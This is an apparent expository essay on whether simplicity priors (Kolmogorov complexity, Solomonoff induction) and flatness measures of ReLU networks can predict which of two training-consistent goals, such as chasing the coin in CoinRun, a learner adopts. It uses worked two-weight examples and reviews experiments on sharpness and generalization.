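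A machine V that reverses the order is easy to build. If a program starts with 1, V outputs goal B and stops. If it starts with 0, V runs the rest of the program on U. V is universal, and every output except B needs a program exactly one bit longer than on U.

| Machine | Length of goal A | Length of goal B | Prior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | 100 bits | 120 bits | 2²⁰ to 1 for A |
| V | 101 bits | 1 bit | 2¹⁰⁰ to 1 for B |

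The theorem holds here. An interpreter for V on U has to contain a description of B, so it is at least 119 bits long, and 2c is far larger than the gap of 20.

These are worst cases, and ordinary languages may agree much more closely. If Python's built-in lists save 200 bits on any program that handles a game level, they save 200 bits on both goals, and the gap stays at 20 bits. But the theorem doesn't show that the gap is this stable. Testing that would require writing both goals in several languages and comparing the lengths.

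Bauwens and colleagues distinguish results that still hold when complexities shift by a bounded amount from results that don't. K is uncomputable on every machine, meaning that no program can compute K(x) for every x. Whether K(x) is even depends on the machine, because on some universal machines every complexity is even and on others every complexity is odd. Which of two particular goals is simpler also depends on the machine, and arguments about which goals an AI system will have sometimes rest on such comparisons.

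### The case for natural machines

Rathmanner and Hutter think dependence on the machine is mostly a "philosophical nuisance". They accept that for any string, however complex, some universal machine gives it a complexity of 1. But whoever designs that machine must already know the string and build it in. Similarly, a new programming language can define the letter j as some enormous string, which makes "print j" a short program. But when a compiler translates that program into assembly language, the low-level code in which a processor's instructions are written, the whole string reappears.

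Some theorists consider only *natural* reference machines, which don't make arbitrary complex strings look simple. A machine might count as natural if it has a short interpreter on an agreed reference machine. The *short compiler assumption* states that for any two natural machines, a single short program on one can run all the programs of the other. If it holds, the constant c, which bounds how much a string's complexity can differ between two machines, is small for every pair of natural machines.

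The universal prior also depends much less on how the possibilities are described than the principle of indifference does, which spreads probability evenly over them. Let θ be an unknown proportion between 0 and 1, such as the share of black balls in an urn. Someone who is indifferent over θ gives a probability of 1/4 that θ is below 1/4. Someone who is indifferent over √θ gives 1/2, because θ is below 1/4 exactly when √θ is below 1/2. The two people have the same information and disagree only because they used different parameters.

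The universal prior puts weight on individual hypotheses instead of spreading it over intervals. Adding a square-root routine to a program that specifies θ = 1/4 gives a program for √θ = 1/2, so the complexity changes by no more than the length of that routine. Rathmanner and Hutter conclude that the prior is approximately invariant under reparametrization. As in the invariance theorem, however, "approximately" means up to an additive constant in program length, and a 30-bit square-root routine could change a weight by a factor of about a billion.

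Rathmanner and Hutter's strongest argument concerns learning. If μ is the true source of the data, the predictor based on the universal prior makes a total expected error, summed over an unlimited sequence, of at most K(μ) ln 2. Moving to a machine on which μ takes 300 bits more raises this limit by about 208, however long the sequence. Any other computable prior gives roughly the same guarantee or a weaker one. The remaining error shrinks as the predictor sees more data. If the data are one picture with a complexity of a million bits, repeated forever, the predictor has little left to learn after seeing the picture once. They add that a learner can start from everything science already knows. Its data sequence is then very long from the outset, so they expect the choice of machine to have little effect on its predictions.

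Two more recent papers in this tradition handle the constants differently. *Realism about the external world* (2026) follows the custom of algorithmic information theory and counts as predictions only statements that don't depend on the choice of universal machine. By that standard, the theory makes no prediction about goals A and B. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) instead proposes that people agree on a minimal reference machine that represents their common knowledge. According to that paper, the exact choice "matters little" if the machine is chosen to keep the constants in the proofs small.

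Researchers have not yet agreed on a reference machine. Rathmanner and Hutter concede that "natural" has no rigorous definition. They also concede that their test presupposes an agreed reference machine, so using the most natural machine as the reference would be circular. They list the issue among the field's outstanding problems, and accept that for any continuation of a short data sequence, some universal machine will predict it.

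Averaging over universal machines doesn't remove the need for a choice. Sterkenburg describes how Markus Müller tried in 2010 to let universal machines imitate one another at random and use the proportions in which they finally appeared as weights. Müller found that the proportions never stabilize, and he concluded that no similar approach could completely remove machine dependence. In *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, Young (2026) proves that a weighted mixture of the priors from all universal machines is itself the prior of another universal machine, and someone still has to choose the weights.

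The restriction to natural machines works well against tricks with very long strings, since hiding a million-bit string in a machine makes its interpreter a million bits long. The restriction works badly for short goals. The machine V above has goal B wired in, yet its interpreter needs to be only slightly longer than 120 bits, so V passes the test if "short" means a few hundred bits. V is plainly rigged, but a language that nobody would call unnatural could favor one goal in the same way. For example, a language for writing games might include a one-word command for the edge of a level and none for coins.

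### Whether simplicity explains the success

*Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) distinguishes two readings of the invariance theorem. If we fix two machines and then consider ever longer stretches of one sequence, its complexities per symbol on the two machines converge. But if we fix a sequence and then choose the machines, the difference between its complexities "can be literally anything". Comparing two goals is closer to the second case, because the goals are given and don't get longer. Committing to a machine in advance stops us from picking one to get the ranking we want, but the goals may still rank differently on another machine.

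In *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg (2016) disputes that simplicity is what makes Solomonoff's method succeed. He reconstructs an argument that he finds suggested in many texts: Solomonoff's predictors favour compressible sequences and are provably reliable, so a preference for simplicity seems to lead to the truth. "Reliable" here means that the predictors' forecasts converge with probability 1 to the true probabilities whenever the source of the data is computable.

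Sterkenburg's reply uses a theorem by Ian Wood, Peter Sunehag and Marcus Hutter, who proved that the predictors Solomonoff's recipe produces across all universal machines are exactly the Bayesian predictors that give positive weight to every *effective* hypothesis. A hypothesis is effective if a program can approximate its probabilities ever more closely from below. The weights must be effective too. Choosing a machine therefore means choosing a prior over the effective hypotheses.

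To prove that such predictors converge, let w be the weight of the true source μ. The predictor's probability ξ(x) for a data sequence x is the weighted sum of the probabilities that all the hypotheses give x, so it is at least w·μ(x). Define the loss on a sequence as −log₂ of the probability given to it. The predictor's loss then exceeds the true source's by at most −log₂ w bits, however long the sequence is. Because this bound is finite, the predictor can't keep making large excess errors forever.

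This derivation does not require simple hypotheses to have larger weights. Suppose someone gives "all emeralds are grue" a weight of 1/2 and "all emeralds are green" a weight of 2⁻²⁰. If the emeralds stay green after the date t, the predictor's total log loss exceeds that of the green hypothesis by at most 20 bits, and the predictor recovers. Sterkenburg attributes this guarantee to *universal dominance*, which means that the predictor's probability never falls below a fixed fraction of any effective hypothesis's probability, and he doubts that Occam's razor adds anything.

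Any prior over infinitely many hypotheses must favour some over most of the others, because the weights can add up to at most 1. Sterkenburg allows that any inductive assumption expresses a simplicity preference in this weak sense. But this doesn't determine which hypotheses are favoured, which a forecaster needs to know. The convergence proofs therefore give no reason to expect a learner to adopt the shorter of two goals.

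Evidence about the training method could give such a reason if it showed that the method weights goals by their length on a particular machine. Showing that the method approximates Solomonoff's in some way isn't enough. Sterkenburg observes that for any computable prediction method, one can pick a universal machine and a limit on computing time that make the method count as an approximation.

### Convergence or computability

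Critics of Solomonoff's theory object that its prior depends on the machine, and supporters usually answer that predictors on different machines converge as data accumulate. Critics also object that no program can compute the prior, and the usual answer is that programs can approximate it. According to Sterkenburg, the philosopher Sven Neth argued in 2023 that nobody can give both answers at once.

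Two computable approximations to Solomonoff's method can disagree forever. The reason goes back to Hilary Putnam, who showed how to construct, for any computable predictor, a sequence of bits that it never learns to predict. At each step, a program runs the predictor and writes down a bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most 1/2. A different computable predictor may learn the same sequence easily.

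This construction does not apply to the ideal predictors, because no program can compute them. But even they do not always converge. For every universal machine, there is another universal machine and a sequence of bits on which the predictors based on the two machines never converge. Sterkenburg's thesis corrects his 2016 paper on this point, which had stated that any two ideal predictors converge. Such sequences have probability zero if the source is computable, so the exception matters less in practice than Neth's point.

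A forecaster can't assume that two networks with different inductive biases would agree if they trained for long enough. One can hold that an idealized reasoner's beliefs do converge and that the computable approximations to them are only calculating tools. But a trained network runs on a computer, so its behaviour is that of one of these approximations.

### When training never separates the goals

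Even the ideal form of convergence wouldn't settle what an agent like the one in CoinRun learns. If goals A and B are two hypotheses about where the reward is, and they agree on every training level, then training doesn't change the prior odds between them, just as green emeralds found before t don't change the odds between "green" and "grue". After a billion levels, the odds are still a million to one for A on machine U and 2¹⁰⁰ to 1 for B on machine V.

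This is consistent with the convergence theorems, which concern a learner's predictions along the sequence it receives. On the training levels, a learner based on U and one based on V both predict the reward correctly, because A and B give the same answer there. The learners agree as fully as the theorems guarantee, but this doesn't show whether they would agree on a level with the coin in the middle.

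Suppose such a level appears and A turns out to be right. If A and B are the only serious candidates, the learner based on V gave the correct outcome a probability of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so it loses 100 bits in one step. The theorems permit this, because A's weight on V is 2⁻¹⁰¹ and the bound on total excess loss is therefore 101 bits. The learner accumulated almost none of that loss while training on the earlier levels. After the bad step, it discards B and makes no further mistake of this kind. One such step hardly matters for a prediction method that runs forever, but it is the only step that matters to someone who wants to know what an agent will do the first time the coin and the wall are in different places.

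Rathmanner and Hutter's bound on future errors reflects this limitation. Its main term is the complexity of the true source given the observations so far. This term is small when the future resembles the past, as with the repeated picture, but stays nearly as large as it was at the start when the future is very different.

The advice to begin with a large stock of prior knowledge can help if that knowledge includes cases that distinguish goal A from goal B. A language model's training text may well describe coins that aren't beside walls, and such cases can shift the odds between A and B. An agent that starts from random weights and sees only the training levels has no such cases. Which goal it learns depends on which is easier for its network to represent and learn, and the length of a Python program is at best indirect evidence of that.

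## How one ReLU network can be made sharp or flat

As a measure of simplicity, flatness has one advantage over program length: an engineer can compute it from the trained weights and the training data, without choosing a programming language that the network never uses. But Dinh and colleagues showed in 2017 that two sets of weights can compute exactly the same function and still differ in sharpness by any factor. Researchers have since proposed several measures that avoid this problem, with mixed results in experiments.

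### Why flat minima were expected to generalize

A network generalizes well if its generalization gap, the difference between its loss on the training data and its loss on new data from the same source, is small. In 1997 Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber argued that flat minima should have small gaps because they have short descriptions. Suppose a weight lies between 0 and 1. If the loss stays low as long as the weight is within 0.1 of its trained value, five candidate values cover the range, and naming one of them takes about 2.3 bits. If the weight has to be within 0.001, covering the range takes 500 candidates, and naming one takes about 9 bits. By the minimum description length principle, the solution that takes fewer bits should overfit less. *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (2026) recounts that Hochreiter and Schmidhuber added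 the condition that a minimum should also be equally flat for each weight.

Twenty years later, Nitish Keskar and colleagues reported that training with large batches, where each update averages over many examples, tended to end at sharper minima and to generalize worse. Dinh and colleagues accept that the minima that generalize well in practice tend to be flatter, but they dispute that flatness explains why they generalize well.

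### Two sets of weights for one function

The smallest case has one input x, one hidden unit and two weights, a and b. The output is b·max(0, a·x). With a single training example, x = 1 and y = 1, and with a positive, the loss is

L(a, b) = ½(ab − 1)²

Every pair of positive weights a and b with ab = 1 has zero loss and computes the same function, which returns x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. These pairs form a curve through (1, 1) and (10, 0.1).

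The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and its largest and smallest eigenvalues are the curvatures in the sharpest and flattest directions. On the curve ab = 1, the Hessian has b² and a² on its diagonal and 1 in the other two entries. One eigenvalue is 0, because the loss doesn't change along the curve. The other is a² + b², which is 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1). By this measure the second network is about fifty times as sharp as the first, even though both networks give the same output for every input.

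The highest loss within a small distance of each point shows a similar contrast. The loss never exceeds about 0.011 within 0.1 of (1, 1), but it reaches 0.5 within 0.1 of (10, 0.1), for instance at b = 0, where the network outputs 0 for every input.

Rescaling changes the bit count in the original argument only for some layer sizes and some codes. If the output may be off by 10 percent, each weight at (1, 1) tolerates an error of 0.1 on its own. At (10, 0.1), a tolerates an error of 1 and b an error of 0.01. If each weight is written on a grid of fixed range, the second network needs 3.3 fewer bits for a and 3.3 more for b, so the total is the same. The total does change when the layers have different sizes: doubling a thousand weights and halving ten reduces it by 990 bits. But a code that records significant digits would give the same total even then, because 10 ± 1 has as many significant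 digits as 1 ± 0.1.

The two networks behave identically until someone trains them further. Suppose a new training example has a target output of 2 at x = 1, and gradient descent takes one step of size 0.01. The network at (1, 1) moves to (1.01, 1.01) and now outputs 1.02. The network at (10, 0.1) moves to (10.001, 0.2) and outputs 2.0002, almost exactly the target. With a step size of 0.1, the outputs are 1.21 and 11.01, respectively.

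Sharpness in the coordinates used for training can also affect where training ends, even though it isn't a property of the function the network computes. Close to a minimum with curvature h, each gradient descent step with step size s multiplies the remaining deviation by 1 − sh, so the deviation grows if h is greater than 2/s. With a step size of 0.1, the limit is 20, so gradient descent can settle at (1, 1) but not at (10, 0.1).

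### What Dinh and colleagues proved

One can multiply one layer by any positive α and divide the next by α without changing the network's output, because max(0, αz) = α·max(0, z). The example in the opening section used α = 2. Dinh and colleagues used this rescaling to challenge three definitions of flatness.

The first definition, which they take from Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, is the volume of the connected region around a minimum in which the loss stays within ε of its value there. They prove that this volume is infinite at every minimum where neither layer is entirely zero:

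1. Take a small box of weights around the minimum, small enough for the loss to stay within ε throughout.
2. Rescale every point in the box by α. The functions are the same, so the losses are too. If the two layers have n₁ and n₂ weights, the volume changes by a factor of α^(n₁ − n₂), which is at least 1 if α is above 1 and multiplies the larger layer.
3. Choose α large enough for the new box not to overlap the old one, and repeat. This gives an endless series of separate boxes, each at least as large as the first, and the intermediate rescalings connect them.

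In the two-weight example, the loss is below 0.005 wherever ab lies between 0.9 and 1.1. The area of that strip between a = 1 and a = A is 0.2 ln A, which grows without limit as A increases. Every minimum is therefore infinitely flat by this definition, so the definition can't rank them.

Curvature fails in the opposite way, because rescaling can give it almost any value. Rescaling divides the curvatures within the first layer by α² and multiplies those within the second by α². Any minimum with some non-zero curvature can therefore be rescaled into another that computes the same function but has a largest curvature above any chosen level. Counting the sharp directions instead doesn't help much. In a deeper network, rescaling can push all but at most n of the non-zero curvatures above any chosen level, where n is the number of weights in the smallest layer.

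One measure of sharpness is the highest loss within a distance ε of the network's weights. Dinh and colleagues make this measure high by shrinking one layer until setting it to zero moves the weights by only ε. The neighbourhood then contains a network that ignores its input, and such a network usually has a high loss. They could not find a similar problem for a version of the measure that searches only a random subspace of the weights.

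These theorems show only that such weights exist, and training may never reach the extreme ones. *Flatness After All?* (Shoham, Mor-Yosef and Avron, 2025) points out that the argument doesn't apply once training includes weight decay, because rescaling changes the penalty even though it doesn't change the function. In the example, the squared L2 norm a² + b² equals the top curvature, so weight decay lowers both as it pulls the network from (10, 0.1) towards (1, 1). The paper concludes that good minima found with weight decay can't be arbitrarily sharp, provided the model isn't arbitrarily confident in its mistakes.

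### Re-describing the network without moving it

Rescaling is operation (b) from the opening section. Dinh and colleagues also have a result about operation (a), in which only the analyst's coordinates change. If new coordinates stretch the neighbourhood of a minimum by a factor of 10, its curvature falls by a factor of 100. Because the stretching can differ from place to place, a change of coordinates can make one minimum much flatter or much sharper than the rest. Dinh and colleagues illustrate this with a one-dimensional loss that has several minima of roughly equal curvature in the original coordinate.

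In the two-weight example, changing the units of the weights reverses which network is sharper without changing either network. Let p = a/10 and q = 10b, so that the loss is ½(pq − 1)². The network at a = 10, b = 0.1 now has coordinates (1, 1) and a top curvature of 2, while the network at a = b = 1 has coordinates (0.1, 10) and a top curvature of 100.01.

Engineers use such coordinates. Weight normalization, for example, takes the direction of a weight vector from another vector v. The length of v has no effect on the network, but changing it can make any minimum arbitrarily sharp or flat in v.

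Dinh and colleagues suspect that the problem began with the Bayesian arguments for flat minima. Those arguments use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Reparametrizing the model doesn't change this divergence, but it can change the flatness measures that replaced it.

### Declaring the metric

A first repair is to state the metric explicitly. Kristiadi and colleagues write it as a matrix G and replace the Hessian H with G⁻¹H. When the coordinates change, H and G change by matching factors, which cancel in the product. The eigenvalues of G⁻¹H are therefore the same in every coordinate system, and so are their sum (the trace) and product (the determinant).

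In the example, suppose the analyst chooses ordinary distance in a and b as the right one. A unit step in p is a step of 10 in a, and a unit step in q is a step of 0.1 in b, so in the new coordinates G has 100 and 0.01 on its diagonal. At p = q = 1, every entry of the network's Hessian is 1. Dividing its rows by 100 and 0.01 gives a trace of 0.01 + 100 = 100.01, the same as in the old coordinates.

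With this correction, flatness no longer depends on the choice of coordinates, but rescaling the weights can still change it. The sharpness is still 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1), whatever coordinates are used. Kristiadi and colleagues leave symmetries of this kind to future work.

### Fisher-based sharpness and its singular directions

To handle rescaling as well, the metric should depend only on what the network computes. The Fisher matrix seems suited to this because it measures only changes in the model's output probabilities. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* uses it as G and defines sharpness as the trace of G⁻¹H. The paper proves that smooth changes of the weights that preserve the function also preserve this trace.

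The proof requires a Fisher matrix with an inverse, which rescaling rules out. Moving along the curve ab = 1 doesn't change the output, so the Fisher length of such a step is zero, and a matrix that assigns zero length to a direction can't be inverted. If we treat the output of the two-weight network as the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1, its Fisher matrix on the curve has rows (b², 1) and (1, a²), so its determinant is a²b² − 1 = 0. The same happens wherever a network's weights can change continuously without changing the function it computes, as they can in every ReLU network with non-zero layers.

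Kristiadi and colleagues note that Fisher matrices are singular (not invertible) in overparametrized networks generally, meaning networks with more weights than they need to fit the data. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* nevertheless assumes that the network is overparametrized and that its Fisher matrix is positive definite, and therefore invertible, near every minimum. *Fisher-Rao Metric, Geometry, and Complexity of Neural Networks* (2017) also assumes invertible matrices in its proof that natural gradient descent, which trains with the Fisher metric, doesn't depend on the parametrization.

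One can ignore the zero-length directions by using a pseudoinverse, which inverts the matrix only where it isn't zero. At a minimum of the example, the Fisher matrix equals the Hessian, so the trace becomes 1 at every point of the curve. The trace then counts the directions in which the output changes and doesn't measure how sharply the loss rises. Shoham and colleagues prove that the two matrices are also equal for a broad class of models if the predicted probabilities match the true ones and the errors are uncorrelated with the derivatives of the outputs. If the matrix is also invertible, Fisher-based sharpness equals the number of weights.

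Practitioners usually add a small positive number to the diagonal instead, which is called damping. With a damping of 1, the score in the example is s/(s + 1), where s = a² + b². That gives 0.67 at (1, 1) and 0.99 at (10, 0.1), so rescaling now changes the score. Describing the same network in new coordinates also changes it, unless the analyst converts the damping term too. Kristiadi and colleagues allow any positive-definite metric, including damped ones, but say that a damped matrix can no longer be interpreted as a distance between the model's outputs.

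The same compromise appears in training methods. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) updates the weights using the gradient at a nearby point where the loss is higher. *Fisher SAM* (2022) chooses that point with the Fisher metric, but keeps only the metric's diagonal and adds a small constant before inverting it. *Monge SAM* (2025) calls this approximation ad hoc and describes an inverse of the form 1/(1 + ηf), where f is a diagonal entry and η is a setting. Where f is close to zero, this inverse is close to 1, its value under the ordinary metric of the given coordinates.

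*Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* also argues that stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each gradient from a batch of examples, favours minima that are flat in the Fisher metric. Its derivation supports only a bias towards flatness in the coordinates used for training. In the derivation, the share of time that training spends near a minimum depends on H alone, and G appears only because the paper multiplies and divides by it, as the paper acknowledges. The paper's bound on the generalization gap has the sharpness in the denominator, so as printed it favours sharper minima, contrary to the accompanying text.

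### Relative flatness and quotients

Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2019), in *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks*, multiply the top curvature with respect to each layer's weights by the squared norm of those weights, which requires no inversion. Scaling a layer by α multiplies its squared norm by α² and divides its curvature by α², so the product does not change. In the example, the first weight's score is a²·b² and the second's is b²·a², and both equal 1 everywhere on the curve.

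Rescaling whole layers doesn't change this relative flatness, but rescaling a single hidden unit can, when its incoming weights are multiplied by a factor and its outgoing weights are divided by the same factor. Petzka and colleagues define further versions for that case, with one score per unit. Recording a weight as its value plus 5 also changes the score, even though the network is the same, because it changes the norm but not the curvature.

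A more general approach, called taking a quotient, treats all weight settings that compute the same function as a single point. For the two-weight network, the product c = ab identifies that point, and the loss ½(c − 1)² has a curvature of 1 at its minimum. Rescaling the weights without changing the function leaves c unchanged, so the curvature stays the same. But c is itself a coordinate, and measuring it in tenths would change the curvature to 0.01. One could also represent each set of equivalent weights by the member with the smallest norm, here (1, 1), where the curvature is 2. A quotient also removes only the symmetries that the analyst has identified.

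Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, found an overlooked symmetry that changes the result of a common shortcut for computing relative flatness. A classifier's last layer has a row of weights for each class, and adding the same vector to every row shifts all the scores equally, which leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged. The layer's exact relative flatness also stays the same, but the shortcut computes an upper bound on it that can grow without limit. Setting one class's row to zero, a standard convention, doubles this bound on average compared with subtracting the mean row from every row. Opazo proposes subtracting the mean row before computing the bound, which gives its lowest value among all the equivalent weights.

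### The local learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed, deals with models whose Fisher matrices are singular. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) counts most models in machine learning among them. The theory looks at how fast the region of low loss shrinks. Let V(ε) be the volume of weights in a fixed neighbourhood of a minimum whose loss is within ε of the minimum's. For small ε,

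V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m − 1)

The exponent λ is the *local learning coefficient*, and m is its multiplicity. For a single weight θ with loss θ², the loss is at most ε over an interval of width 2ε^(1/2), so λ is ½. With loss θ⁴, the width is 2ε^(1/4) and λ is ¼. A lower λ means that more of the nearby weights have close to the minimum loss. If the data determine all d weights separately, λ is d/2, the value that *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) gives for ordinary statistical models.

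For the two-weight network, the low-loss region is a strip along the curve, and the strip's width shrinks as the square root of ε. So λ is ½ at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), less than the d/2 = 1 it would be if the loss determined each weight separately. The strip's infinite length doesn't affect λ, because λ is defined using only a neighbourhood of each point.

Neither operation changes the coefficient, which is why *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (2026) presents it as a new notion of flatness. A smooth change of coordinates with a smooth inverse stretches small regions by factors between two positive limits, so it alters c but not the exponent. Rescaling is also such a change, and it maps the neighbourhood of one set of weights onto the neighbourhood of the other without altering any loss.

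The theorem requires the change of variables to have a smooth inverse, and without one λ can change. For example, replacing θ with u³ keeps the same available functions but turns the loss θ² into u⁶, which lowers λ at zero from ½ to 1/6. The inverse here is the cube root, which isn't smooth at zero.

Ignoring c can also lead to errors, much like ignoring the additive constant between two universal machines. *Patterning* (2026) states the theory's main prediction, that among solutions with equal loss a Bayesian learner prefers the one with the lower coefficient. This preference grows roughly as n^(λ₂ − λ₁), where n is the number of training examples. With coefficients of ½ and 1 and ten thousand examples, the factor is 100. A prior a hundred times denser around the second solution would cancel this preference, as would a hundredfold difference in the constants.

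The table collects the results for the two-weight network.

| Measure | At (1, 1) | At (10, 0.1) | Survives re-description (a)? | Survives rescaling (b)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top curvature | 2 | 100.01 | No | No |
| Curvature with ordinary distance in a and b declared as the metric | 2 | 100.01 | Yes | No |
| Fisher-based sharpness, exact | Undefined | Undefined | Where the matrix has an inverse | No inverse exists |
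| Fisher-based sharpness, damping of 1 | 0.67 | 0.99 | Only with converted damping | No |
| Relative flatness of each layer | 1 | 1 | Not in general | Yes, for whole layers |
| Curvature in the product ab | 1 | 1 | Only with a declared metric | Yes |
| Local learning coefficient | ½ | ½ | Yes, if the change and its inverse are smooth | Yes |

### Invariance does not choose the metric

Measured by Euclidean distance in a and b, (10, 0.1) is fifty times as sharp as (1, 1), but measured by Euclidean distance in p and q, the reverse is true. Two people who choose these different metrics can still disagree about which network is sharper, even if both convert their metrics correctly between coordinates.

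Shoham and colleagues therefore argue that the metric has to fit the purpose, and that whether a flat or a sharp minimum is better can depend on that purpose. If the aim is to recover the true weights from a limited sample, the natural metric is the ordinary distance between the estimated and true weights. For a calibrated model (one whose predicted probabilities match the true ones) without weight decay, the expected squared error is proportional to the trace of H⁻¹, under the same condition on the errors as before. This trace is smaller when the curvature is larger, so sharp minima give more precise estimates of the weights.

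They then measure the distance between two sets of weights by how much the losses differ from example to example, which has more to do with generalization. With that metric too, the expected squared distance from the best solution falls as the curvature rises. Flatness becomes desirable again when they add weight decay and ask about the generalization gap. The quantity that matters is then the *soft rank* of the Hessian:

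soft rank = sum over the eigenvalues h of h/(h + w)

Here w is the strength of weight decay. An eigenvalue far above w adds about 1 to the soft rank, and one far below w adds almost 0, so the soft rank is roughly the number of directions in which the data constrain the weights more strongly than weight decay does. Shoham and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions and with weak weight decay, the expected gap approaches the soft rank divided by the number of training examples.

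The soft rank isn't invariant under either operation, but it can be nearly invariant. With w = 0.001, it is 0.9995 at (1, 1) and 0.99999 at (10, 0.1), even though the top curvature is about fifty times larger at the second point. Unlike most of the invariant measures, the soft rank has a justification for its metric, because the engineer applied the weight decay in particular coordinates.

### Experiments on flatness and generalization

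Petzka and colleagues reported an early success for relative flatness. They trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, nine times for each combination of four kinds of initial weights and four batch sizes. Across these networks, a version of their measure for the last hidden layer correlated at 0.91 with the generalization gap. Rescaling the layers by random factors between 5 and 25 preserved this correlation but removed nearly all of the correlation between curvature alone and the gap.

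Shoham and colleagues trained three architectures on three image datasets, varying the number of training examples, weight decay, batch size and step size. They computed each measure from training data, using the Fisher matrix in place of the Hessian, and compared its ranking of the networks with their ranking by generalization gap. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the two rankings order every pair of networks the same way and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. The soft rank scored 0.84, the trace 0.28 and the top eigenvalue 0.08. This means the soft rank put about 92 percent of pairs in the right order and the top eigenvalue about 54 percent, compared with 50 percent expected by chance.

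Part of the soft rank's advantage may come from the weight decay strength in its formula, which varied between the runs and directly affects the gap. The only other measure that did well, a regularized log determinant (0.82), also includes the weight decay strength. The result is still evidence against the claim that a measure must be invariant to be useful.

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, tested sharpness measures designed to stay the same when layers are rescaled. For each of ten random seeds, they trained a network under each of six conditions, using the same initial weights and data order. The baseline had no extra regularization, and the other conditions added weight decay, data augmentation (random rotations and crops), SAM or combinations of these. The table gives averages for ResNet-18, a standard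 image network, on CIFAR-10. The Fisher–Rao norm measures the length of the weight vector with the Fisher matrix as its metric. Higher values in the last two columns mean sharper minima.

| Condition | Test accuracy | Fisher–Rao norm | Relative flatness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 72.0% | 0.032 | 34.6 |
| Weight decay | 72.1% | 0.065 | 59.8 |
| SAM | 79.4% | 0.107 | 75.1 |
| Augmentation | 88.6% | 3.94 | 2,903 |
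| Augmentation and SAM | 90.8% | 5.57 | 4,971 |

The flattest networks were the least accurate, and the most accurate ones were more than a hundred times as sharp on both measures. Even SAM, which was designed to find flat minima, usually made networks sharper. The sharper networks also did better on corrupted images and agreed more with each other across seeds. But on TinyImageNet, a harder set of images, SAM alone gave slightly flatter networks that were also more accurate than the baseline. Among networks trained without regularization, flatter ones also tended to have smaller generalization gaps.

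Mason-Williams and colleagues interpret sharpness as a sign of how complex the learned function is. In a smaller experiment, they trained networks to separate two rings of points and found sharper minima when the rings were closer together, although every network classified all the test points correctly.

Confidence is a simpler explanation for at least some of this. Opazo gives a formula for the curvature of a classifier's last layer on a single example. With two classes, one factor in the formula is p(1 − p), where p is the probability the network assigns to the right answer. That factor falls from 0.0099 at p = 0.99 to about 0.000001 at p = 0.999999. The baseline networks fitted their training images perfectly, while the best networks still got about 2 percent of them wrong. A network that is almost certain about every training image is at a flat minimum whether or not its certainty carries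 over to new images.

The experiments in *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* also give mixed support for the flatness account. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, raising the batch size from 32 to 512 raised the average sharpness from 388 to 71,656 and lowered accuracy from 98.5 to 97.7 percent, as the flatness account predicts. On CIFAR-10, the middle batch size gave the best accuracy and an intermediate sharpness. When step sizes were compared, the flattest network had the lowest accuracy, 60.9 percent, which the paper attributes to unstable training. On MNIST, the paper's sharpness measure is almost exactly proportional to ordinary curvature, with a ratio of about 500 in nearly every run, although the paper says its measure tracks generalization in ways that ordinary curvature does not. One would expect this proportionality if the damping constant,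 rather than the Fisher matrix, dominated the measure's denominator.

Researchers can't tell from correlations whether flatness causes good generalization, so some have changed flatness directly during training. Opazo shows how the shortcut for relative flatness can spoil such an experiment. He took 45 pairs of networks whose predicted probabilities differed by less than one part in ten billion. In each pair, he shifted one network's last-layer rows to make the shortcut's value a hundred times as large. After a single update that included the shortcut in the training objective, the predicted probabilities had separated in every pair. For five ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, some differed by 0.99 or more between the paired networks. With the centred version, the paired image networks' predicted probabilities stayed within a ten-trillionth of each other.

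The pairs also continued to match when training used only the ordinary loss. Adding a vector to every row leaves the gradients unchanged, whereas rescaling the layers changes them, as in the two-weight network. The hundredfold shifts were deliberate, and in ordinary training the shortcut started only 10 to 12 percent above its centred value. In longer runs on CIFAR-10, networks trained to make the shortcut large were on average 10.6 percentage points less accurate than their counterparts. Their accuracy recovered after Opazo removed the term that enlarged the shortcut and adjusted the optimizer. He concludes that these runs don't settle whether generalization requires flatness.

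### When two functions fit the training data

All these studies measure how well a network does on images like those it trained on, or on corrupted copies of them, and each image has one right answer. But in CoinRun, chasing the coin and running to the right-hand end both generalize perfectly to new levels like those in training. Both have a generalization gap of zero, so even a measure that predicted the gap without error wouldn't distinguish them.

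In the simplest case, the two solutions are equally flat even though they disagree outside the training data. An example is the linear learner from the opening section, with "coin" and "right-hand end" as its two features. The loss is ½(w₁ + w₂ − 1)², and every entry of its Hessian is 1 wherever the weights are. The top curvature is therefore 2 both at (1, 0), which responds only to coins, and at (0, 1), which responds only to the right-hand end. The local learning coefficient is ½ at both points. In other cases, flatness could differ between the two solutions and influence which one training finds.

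Relative flatness varies along this line of solutions only because it contains the norm. Petzka and colleagues note that in linear regression it reduces to a multiple of the squared L2 norm. Both single-feature solutions score 2. If the coin feature has the value 3 instead of 1, as in the earlier change of units, the coin solution becomes (⅓, 0) and scores 1.1, while the other scores 10. The measure now favours the coin because of a choice of units that the forecaster could have known before training.

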